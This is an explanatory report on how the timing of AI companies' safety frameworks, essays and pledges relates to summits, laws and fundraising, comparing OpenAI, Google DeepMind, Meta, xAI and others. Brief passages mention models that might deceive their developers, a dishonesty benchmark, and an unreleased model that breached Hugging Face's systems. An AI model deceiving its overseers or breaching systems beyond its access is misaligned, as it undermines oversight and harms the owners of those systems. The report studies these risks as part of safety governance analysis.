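# Timing of AI company safety publications around summits, legislation and fundraising

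## What AI companies publish about safety, and the events it is compared with

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly publish documents about the dangers of those systems and how they intend to handle them. Many of these documents come out close to a government summit, a legislative hearing, the start of a new law or a sale of shares. When a company publishes a safety document a few days before such an event, some critics think it wanted to look responsible while people were watching. Others answer that a deadline or a product launch set the date, or that the timing was a coincidence. The dispute goes back at least to October 2023, when several companies published safety policies just before the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park.

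### The publications

A safety publication is any public document in which an AI company says how it handles risks from its models. Four kinds come up in arguments about timing.

A safety framework is a company policy stating which model capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A strategy post is an essay in which a company or its chief executive sets out how advanced AI should be made safe. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. It continues a September essay in which he called for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pledges are promises that companies make jointly or to governments. In the Seoul commitments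 of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more signed later. Companies also publish warnings. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Companies have more control over the timing of some of these kinds of publication than others. A company can delay an essay by a month without anybody noticing. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra the night before it published the warning, so it had little time to plan the date. A framework probably takes months to write, so the company can see which events are coming and speed up or delay publication.

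Frameworks, the main evidence in the dispute, consist mainly of conditional promises. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model turns out to help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements: capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it), deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a schedule for those tests, oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. All twelve companies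 describe deployment safeguards, but only eight give conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded four risks (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical, and scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if every score was high or below. For cybersecurity, "high" meant, among other things, that a model with tools could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled.

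Outsiders have trouble finding out whether a company follows such rules. Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments of compliance remain limited and that no standardised audits exist. This may be partly why dates, which anyone can check, attract so much attention.

### The events and the deadlines

People compare these publications with four kinds of events. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in India (February 2026). Legislatures hold hearings, votes and less formal sessions such as the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Laws take effect on set dates, and the most relevant here are the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Companies raise money through private funding rounds or by listing their shares on a stock market.

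Who controls an event's date affects how to interpret a safety publication that appears near it. Governments announce summits months ahead, and a law's text usually states its effective date, so a company can plan around both but can seldom move them. A hearing may come at short notice. With fundraising, the company has a large say in the timing of both the round and the safety post. It could have moved either to keep them apart, so a post near its own funding round raises a different question from the same post near a summit.

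Companies have more freedom over some publication dates than others. An agreed deadline is one that companies accepted voluntarily, with no legal penalty for missing it. For example, signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. A legal deadline comes from a law that provides penalties. Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write a framework, comply with it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on their websites. A chosen date is any date not set by either kind of deadline.

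Some publications are hard to classify under these definitions. A deadline fixes only the latest acceptable day, so a company that publishes three months early has still made a choice. A legal duty can also explain why a document exists without explaining its date. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, a second framework next to its Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit the new legal requirements. In it, OpenAI identifies the document as both its framework under the Californian act and its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian act had by then applied for almost five months, so the legal requirements explain why OpenAI published the document but do little to explain why it did so on 28 May.

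If twenty companies have promised to publish frameworks by a summit, many of the frameworks are likely to appear in the week before it, whatever the companies hoped to gain. A sceptic can still ask why the companies signed, or why they accepted a summit as the deadline, but the publication dates don't help answer those questions.

### The suspicion and its rivals

The timing of a publication can raise the suspicion of positioning, which means publishing mainly to influence how regulators, investors, customers or the public see the company. A mild version of this suspicion appears in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The article discusses OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a strategy post in which the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligent systems may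 become relative to people. Landymore noted that the post appeared on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release and only hours after Amodei's essay. He drew no explicit conclusion from either fact, but his article mocks Altman for fearing what his own company builds, which suggests that he found the timing suspicious.

The two facts support different explanations for the timing. A publicist would plan for an anniversary weeks ahead, whereas answering a rival's essay within hours suggests haste, unless OpenAI knew the essay was coming. Both explanations involve positioning, but the date alone is not enough to choose between them, and it fits equally well with Altman and Brockman having finished the text that weekend.

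The suspicion that a company timed a publication around an event is credible only if the company knew about the event, could have published at another time, and stood to gain from publishing close to it. There are three rival explanations for the timing, in which these conditions do not all hold.

A deadline may have moved the date, in which case the company was not free, or not entirely.

A model release may also have shifted a publication's date. OpenAI has committed to publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier model, and in April 2025 it listed six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which it had done so. A company that releases models often will therefore publish about safety often, on a schedule that its engineers largely set. For example, *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported that Astra had met OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking and described the safeguards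 OpenAI required for the release. Test results and accidents can also shift a date. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and promised to revise its framework, citing the findings about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

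Even this date has a second possible trigger. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The timing could therefore have had a reputational motive or an operational one. The operational explanation seems stronger because the post describes costly measures that must have been under way before the news report, but this does not rule out a reputational motive. A launch is also a commercial event, so showing that it set the date would rule out the summit as the trigger, but the company may still have wanted to reassure its customers.

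The remaining explanation is that events are so frequent that any publication will fall near one. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, and three publications each linked the revision to a different event. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* placed it shortly after reports that the company had cut its safety testing short. Investing.com, in *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), placed it after a TED interview in which Altman faced questions about safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, placed it right before the release of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. All three were right about the timing, but none established any other connection between the revision and the event.

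Safety publications are as closely spaced as the events they are compared with. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 alone, and their count excludes essays, pledges and warnings. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an overview of its safeguards from training to deployment, on 18 November, one day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing could be an attempt to share the attention on a rival, but it could just as easily be a coincidence. Telling the two apart requires a base rate, the share of publications that would fall near some event if their dates were unrelated to events.

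### Which date to count

Most frameworks have several dates: the day the company first announced the policy, the day it published the full text, the day the policy took effect, and the day of each later revision. The comparisons above assume a single date, and the Preparedness Framework shows how much the choice of date affects them.

In late October 2023, OpenAI used *Frontier risk and preparedness* to announce a new Preparedness team and promise a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), dated 26 October, makes the same promise under the name Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explicitly linked that document to the Bletchley summit by subtitling it "An Update for the UK AI Safety Summit". The Decoder also noted in *OpenAI's newest safety team prepares for catastrophic AI risks* that the announcement came just ahead of the summit. OpenAI published the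 full framework on 18 December and a second version in April 2025.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Distance from the nearest summit's opening | What else was near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Announced that a framework was in development | 6 days before Bletchley | The summit was the stated occasion |
| 18 December 2023 | Published the full text as a beta | 47 days after Bletchley | A Senate AI forum, 12 days earlier |
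| 15 April 2025 | Published version 2 | 64 days after Paris | The release of o3, the next day |
| 18 August 2026 | Announced a further revision | About six months after the India summit | The Astra findings and the Hugging Face breach |

Suppose an analyst counts a publication as near a summit if it falls within a window of fourteen days either side. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework qualifies if it is dated by its announcement, but if it is dated by its full text, it qualifies only when the analyst widens the window to sixty days. If the analyst also counts legislative events, the full text, published in December, qualifies even at fourteen days, because Aleksander Mądry, then OpenAI's head of Preparedness, had submitted a statement to a Senate AI Insight Forum (2023) on 6 December. Version 2 of the framework falls outside both windows for summits but was published very close to a product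 launch.

The effective date adds less information for company policies, which usually apply from the day they are published, and it can mislead. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the December framework as "enacted" on 18 December and the October update as "enacted" on 26 October, even though OpenAI wrote in the update that it was still developing the framework. Anyone who took dates from the database without reading the texts would wrongly count the October update as a policy in force.

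The right date to use depends on the claim. A critic who thinks OpenAI wanted credit at Bletchley should use the date of the announcement, when OpenAI could get attention for a promise that committed it to the least. The October texts name the risks that OpenAI meant to track but contain no thresholds and no rule about which models it may deploy. The critic must also accept that OpenAI published the rules 53 days after the announcement, with no summit approaching, which counts against the view that the announcement was only for show. Whether a company met an agreed or legal deadline can be judged only by the date it published the full text. That date is also the sensible default for other claims, because readers can't judge what the company has committed to until then.

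The worst way to date a publication is to pick whichever of its dates is closest to an event, because a framework with four dates then has four chances to look suspicious. Counting the announcement and the full text separately turns one piece of work into two data points. Whichever rule analysts use, they need to set it before they start comparing dates with events.

Revisions should be counted separately when they change what the company has promised, as OpenAI's April 2025 revision did. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, replaced the four risk levels with two thresholds, and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is labelled only with the date of that update, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety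 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) traces most of the document back to 2023. Both dates are defensible, though they are sixteen months apart.

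## Safety policies published for the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

In September 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The request explains why the policies appeared in late October, but not their content. Companies may have written down rules they already followed or made promises they would not otherwise have made, and comparing the documents partly shows which.

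### The request and the replies

On 4 September 2023 the UK Government announced five objectives for a summit on 1 and 2 November. One was to work out what individual organisations should do to improve the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, began formal talks with countries and companies that week. By the end of the month she had asked the companies for their safety policies.

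The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that the companies had to cover:

- responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance which dangerous abilities would make the developer slow down or pause
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- sharing information about models
- security, including protection of the weights
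- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on risks
- monitoring for misuse
- controls on training data

Google DeepMind (2023) said in its reply that the government had asked about seven areas. Its answers cover all nine, so the government may have expanded or regrouped the list.

On Thursday 26 October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, set out the risks of AI and announced an AI Safety Institute. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies as publishing on Friday 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI's update for the summit is dated 26 October, possibly because early morning in London is still the previous evening in San Francisco. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), a summary of its reply, appeared on the Friday. The summit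 opened the following Wednesday.

At least two of these pages changed after the dates they carry. The government's list of policies, dated 27 October, includes a seventh company, Inflection, which that day's press notice omits. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (31 October 2023) calls Inflection a late addition. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its review also quotes a sentence from OpenAI's update with the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy", where the archived copy has "Preparedness Framework". OpenAI evidently changed the name later without changing the date, which helps to explain why its October texts use two names for the planned framework.

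No law required the companies to reply. The government later said, in a statement published by the UK Parliament, that it had worked with companies and encouraged them to publish. The arrangement was in effect an agreed deadline. The six October policies therefore have a common cause, and an analyst who counts them as separate coincidences will overstate how often companies choose on their own to publish near summits.

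### How much of the content was new

Alongside the replies, the government published its own list of 42 practices, sorted into the nine areas. It presented the list as a reference and did not require anyone to adopt the practices. Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the six replies with this list. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked the scores.

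| Company | Score | What raised or lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Had published a scaling policy, but gave few details about its training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Was still preparing its scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had promised a scaling policy but not published it |
| Amazon | 58% | Gave a short reply with no commitment to third-party audits |
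| Meta | 48% | Lost most points on securing weights and monitoring misuse |

The government published the 42 practices on the same day as the replies, so some gaps in the replies may concern questions the companies did not know they had to answer. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government had worded it too broadly. None met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data.

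Nate Soares, the main author of MIRI's review, thought that none of the policies came close to adequate, but he and his colleague Matthew Gray ranked the companies in a similar order, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Meta at the bottom. Gray doubted how much such rankings can show. One company offered people who report flaws up to $15,000 and another offered up to $20,000. He could not tell whether that difference mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He thought a meaningful evaluation would also have to look at the companies' track records.

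Much of the material in the replies was older than the request. Microsoft arranged its policies under the government's nine headings but presented them as progress on commitments it had adopted in July 2023, including a set agreed with the White House. In its full reply, Microsoft (2023) marked which items came from the White House commitments and which it had added independently. OpenAI described tests it had run before releasing GPT-4, in which the model shortened some research relevant to weapons of mass destruction by several hours, and a joint board with Microsoft that had already reviewed GPT-4's deployment. Google DeepMind distinguished processes that were "already embedded" from practices it was still building or exploring, and said its internal review council had met regularly for more than five years. These are the companies' own accounts, but they would have found it hard to fabricate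 tests of named models and a standing committee between September and late October.

Scaling policies were the main exception. Anthropic had published one in September and could link to it. OpenAI announced a team and promised a policy, and DeepMind sketched an approach it was considering. Companies could describe what they already had in response to the government's request, but a few weeks was too short to develop a framework from scratch. The summit may still have mattered because it got OpenAI and DeepMind to say publicly that they were working on frameworks, so outsiders could notice if none appeared.

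### OpenAI's framework of 18 December 2023

OpenAI published its promised framework in December 2023, a month after a leadership crisis. Business Insider's *OpenAI is giving its board veto powers over Sam Altman* (2023) recounts that the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and that he returned days later. The framework gave the board the right to reverse decisions by the company's leaders.

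Several journalists connected the framework to OpenAI's leadership turmoil. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) presents it as another sign that OpenAI was giving its directors more power after the turmoil. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenAI as "retrenching" after the leadership shakeup. On this reading, OpenAI needed to show that somebody could still restrain its chief executive, weeks after a board had tried and failed to remove him.

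Alternatively, OpenAI may have been finishing work it had announced in October. In his Senate statement of 6 December, Mądry had already listed the framework's elements: tracking risks through tests, searching for unknown risks, setting safety baselines, giving the technical work to the Preparedness team, and creating an advisory body. The published framework lists the same five in the same order. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that the Preparedness team had only four people at the time and that the framework ran to 27 pages. For a team of that size, less than eight weeks from announcement to publication does not look suspiciously long.

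The board's power to overrule, which made the headlines, is the best evidence that the crisis influenced the framework. In October OpenAI had promised a "governance structure for accountability and oversight", but neither that post nor Mądry's statement mentions the board of directors. Both descriptions were short, so the provision may have been in the drafts all along. Still, the October plan probably accounts for the framework and most of its content, while the crisis accounts for some of the emphasis on the board. Neither explains why OpenAI chose 18 December specifically.

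The value of the board's new power is disputable. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed it because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. But he objected that, unless the board stepped in, the leaders could go ahead with a risky release without the consent of the board, the advisory group or the Preparedness team. The chief executive also appointed the advisory group's members. Mowshowitz still thought the framework contained real and demanding commitments, though it was vague in places. For example, he preferred OpenAI's schedule of tests at every doubling of computing power to Anthropic's, which required them only at every fourfold increase. If he is right about how demanding the commitments were, OpenAI took on more than it needed for good publicity alone.

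### Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul summit

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit opened in Seoul. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and said the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The framework is based on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a role in causing severe harm. The levels cover autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. DeepMind planned to run "early warning" tests often enough to notice when a model was approaching a level, and then to protect the weights and restrict access to the dangerous ability. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the company would repeat the tests after every sixfold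 increase in training compute or three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

DeepMind openly linked its framework to the Seoul summit. *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), published on 20 May, presented the framework as a contribution to international discussions on managing risk. Donelan had requested the October replies, but no known government request covered the framework, so DeepMind chose the 17 May publication date itself. The Seoul commitments, signed the following week, gave companies until February 2025 to publish a framework. DeepMind was therefore about nine months early and knew when it signed that it already had one.

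In October 2023 Google DeepMind had already described a plan to sort models into risk categories before training, monitor them during training and apply safeguards matched to the category. It was working on tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomous replication and persuasion. The May framework kept the first three as domains, with replication under autonomy, and replaced persuasion with machine learning research. Albergotti also reported that DeepMind had worked on early warning systems for over a year. The summit may have determined when DeepMind published and how complete the text was, but DeepMind did not create the approach for the summit.

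In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, one critic hoped that the company was "rushing to get something out" before the Seoul summit and would soon share something stronger. The critic saw the summit as a possible excuse for a thin document, whereas critics more often treat such timing as grounds for suspicion. The post complained that the framework contained no commitments, and that DeepMind had not published a plan for what it would do when a model triggered its tests. A second post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, put the full document at just six pages.

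Google DeepMind kept revising its framework after the summit, which gives some support to the charitable view. It issued a third version in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and, in April 2026, added a new kind of threshold, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some domains. These revisions came too late to satisfy a critic who wanted more within months.

### OpenAI's safety update of 21 May 2024

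OpenAI (2024) published a safety update, subtitled "Sharing our practices as part of the AI Seoul Summit", on the day the summit opened. It listed ten practices that the company already used, including testing by outsiders before release (more than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o), monitoring for abuse, child protection, election integrity and oversight by the board. Almost none of this was new. OpenAI also acknowledged that it would need stronger security and more time for safety tests before major launches, and promised further details "in the coming weeks".

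OpenAI published its safety update for the Seoul summit the week after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which was created to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had also published an update for the Bletchley summit, when no such departures had occurred, so an update for Seoul was to be expected anyway. The timing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI published its list of safety practices to limit the damage from the departures, though a critic could reasonably suspect this.

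In its October 2023 update, OpenAI named Sutskever and Leike as leaders of the Superalignment team, set a goal of solving the control problem within four years, and planned to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to the effort. The May 2024 update mentions neither the team nor the computing power. OpenAI wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI", which makes the loss of one team sound less important.

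A week after the Seoul summit, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) treated it as a replacement for the safety team that Altman had dismantled weeks earlier. *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* (Nover) noted that OpenAI had also announced it was training a successor to GPT-4. The committee could have been the follow-up promised at Seoul, an answer to angry employees or preparation for the new model. Any of these would have been a reason to announce it in late May.

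## The February 2025 deadline before the Paris summit

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Seoul summit commitments. The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the companies had almost nine months, compared with the few weeks companies had before Bletchley to answer a government's request for their safety policies. Twelve companies have published frameworks by METR's count, and six of them first did so in the week before the summit opened or on opening day.

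### What the companies promised

The commitments have eight paragraphs. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before they deploy it, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They have to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples. They also have to explain how their safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, and what they will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard is good enough, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. The remaining paragraphs cover better safety methods, responsibilities inside the company, public reporting and the role of outsiders.

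Nothing in these paragraphs lets a company drop a safeguard because it is expensive or because rivals do without it. But companies may change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the changes publicly. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to report. They also don't make anyone responsible for judging whether a document is good enough.

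On Friday 7 February 2025, just before the summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had signed the commitments: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the same date for the additions.

The approaching summit explains why these four signed when they did better than the deadline does, since the deadline did not apply to companies that had not signed. Signing also required little of some of them. Magic already had a framework, while MiniMax and 01.AI accepted an obligation that fell due three days later and had still not met it at the end of 2025. The companies may have agreed before 7 February, which is only the day officials updated the list.

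### Who published, and when

The fullest list of frameworks is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines it with dates from the companies' own documents.

| Signatory | Signed | What it published | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2025** | | | |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, with a second version in the week before Paris |
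| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| **Just before the summit** | | | |
| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | The week before Paris |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Probably 6–9 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably 6–9 February 2025 |
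| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 |
| **Late** | | | |
| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | Draft on 10 February 2025, finished version on 20 August 2025 |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025, probably after the deadline |
| **Something else** | | | |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of its existing governance practices | By March 2025 |
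| Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for AI that runs on devices | By March 2025 |
| **No framework** | | | |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None | |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | February 2025 | None | |

Some of the February dates are inferred. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", presumably because staff finished the text on 9 February. The address of G42's file contains digits that give 6 February if read as a computer time stamp. METR appears to list the companies in order of publication, and its list places Cohere and Microsoft between G42 and Amazon, so they probably published between those two. Nvidia comes after xAI, which suggests that it published after the deadline, although it had signed only three days before.

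The number of early publishers is consistent with another count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. If the total was twelve, at most five companies had frameworks before the year began.

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. In the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR said both had written similar documents in response to the commitments, but left them out of its count of twelve. The commitments explicitly required companies to address severe risks, and IBM's document does not. A lenient count could include both companies, making fourteen publishers out of twenty, but twelve better reflects what the companies promised.

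### Conditions in the Meta and Google DeepMind frameworks

Meta's framework has a fairly strict rule that Meta will stop developing a model if it reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But the thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so an ability that other tools already provide may not count. Meta also promises to protect a model against hacking and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

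Google DeepMind attached a different condition to its second version. It recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, criticised both conditions that week. He thought that "commercially practicable" reduced Meta's promise to doing whatever was in its interest. He also asked whether documents with such conditions fulfilled the Seoul commitments. He still thought it was good that companies had stated their intentions publicly, partly because this might help turn the standards into law.

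DeepMind's condition is easier to defend than Meta's. If one developer guards its weights carefully and a rival with an equally dangerous model does not, a thief can steal from the rival instead, so the first developer's precautions do society little good. But the commitments make no exception for this case. A company that relaxed its safeguards because its rivals had none would break its promise unless the remaining risk stayed below its own threshold. Meta's condition has no comparable justification, since almost any safeguard costs money and Meta did not say how much it would spend.

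Meta had no framework and needed one by 10 February, whereas DeepMind had met the deadline nine months early, so the revision it published that week was voluntary. The revision made some substantive changes, including new capability levels for models that might deceive their developers while appearing to share their goals.

### xAI's draft and the missing final version

On the day the summit opened, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) published a safety framework marked as a draft. xAI expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", so the draft imposed no rules on models the company had already built or was building. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. Ten days later, xAI (2025) issued another draft that again promised an update within three months.

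xAI missed its own deadline for the final version, as the Midas Project noticed and Wiggers reported on 13 May in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (2025). *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) gives the deadline as 10 May. Counting three months from the second draft would make it 20 May, which xAI also missed. In July, the company released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). The finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the 10 May deadline and more than six months after the summit.

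xAI's finished August version was more complete than its February draft in some respects and weaker in others. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders. By December 2025, METR credited xAI with accountability measures and conditions for halting deployment, neither of which it had found in the draft. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that "would" had become "may" in many places. The draft had committed xAI to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In August, xAI wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped the commitment to external testing.

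Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. It may not have counted as a future model under the draft, depending on when its development began. Still, the sequence is awkward for xAI, because it removed the thresholds soon after one of its models had passed them.

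For the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, xAI's main test for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic cases of this risk. If that is right, xAI could pass its own test without learning much about the risk.

xAI was honest in calling its document a draft, and a company with no framework may reasonably need more time than one revising an old text. But xAI had known the date since May 2024. It published on the last possible day and then missed its own, less conspicuous deadline, which suggests that it cared more about having something to show at the summit than about finishing the work.

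### OpenAI's progress report

OpenAI had published its framework almost fourteen months before the deadline, so it did not need to publish anything more. On 7 February it nevertheless released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it said it had prepared ahead of the Paris summit. The update summarises the December 2023 framework, lists the safety reports published with recent models, and describes tests that the American and British AI safety institutes had run on OpenAI's o1 models. It ends with a page on social benefits, including a clean energy hackathon and a telephone number for reaching ChatGPT, neither of which relates to severe risks.

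OpenAI also announced that it was revising the framework and planned to publish the new version later in the year. It published the revision on 15 April, 67 days later, and apparently did not try to finish it in time for Paris. OpenAI seems to have timed the summary to the summit, but not the policy. It had also published an update for each of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

Anthropic, which had published first, left its policy unchanged for the Paris summit. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy to October 2024 and version 2.1 to March 2025, with nothing in between. Of the other two companies that had frameworks before Seoul, DeepMind revised its framework and OpenAI summarised its existing work. If the summit's publicity had been a strong enough reason to publish frameworks, all three would probably have had something new to show.

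### How good the frameworks were

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February. It had graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had kept their promise and how good their policies were. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. Ten signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every component of the commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, breaks the results down into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short.

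These numbers fit METR's list. By METR's standard, six of the original signatories had no framework and ten had one. If the six that fell short are the same companies, then four of the ten with frameworks, including Meta and xAI, failed because of what they had published. The grades are one organisation's judgement, and Johnston advised people not to take them too seriously. But he was disappointed by the policies and thought they differed mainly in how vague they were.

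METR's March 2025 comparison only records which of nine common elements each framework contains, without grading them. Three frameworks, from Cohere, xAI and Nvidia, had no conditions for halting either development or deployment. All three date from February or March 2025, and the missing conditions relate to the most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments. G42's and Microsoft's first frameworks, however, covered all nine elements.

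Stelling and colleagues examined the texts much more closely, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores range from 0%, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100%. A firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may" act. Two researchers made the initial assessments and two others reviewed them.

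The median score was 18%, but a company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The table shows these scores alongside how many of METR's nine elements each framework includes.

| Company | First published | METR elements, March 2025 | Stelling score | Revised before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before 2025 | 9 | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | Before 2025 | 9 | 33% | Yes |
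| G42 | For the deadline | 9 | 24% | No |
| Meta | For the deadline | 8 | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | Before 2025 | 9 | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | For the deadline | 9 | 18% | No |
| Amazon | For the deadline | 8 | 18% | No |
| xAI | For the deadline | 5 | 16% | Yes |
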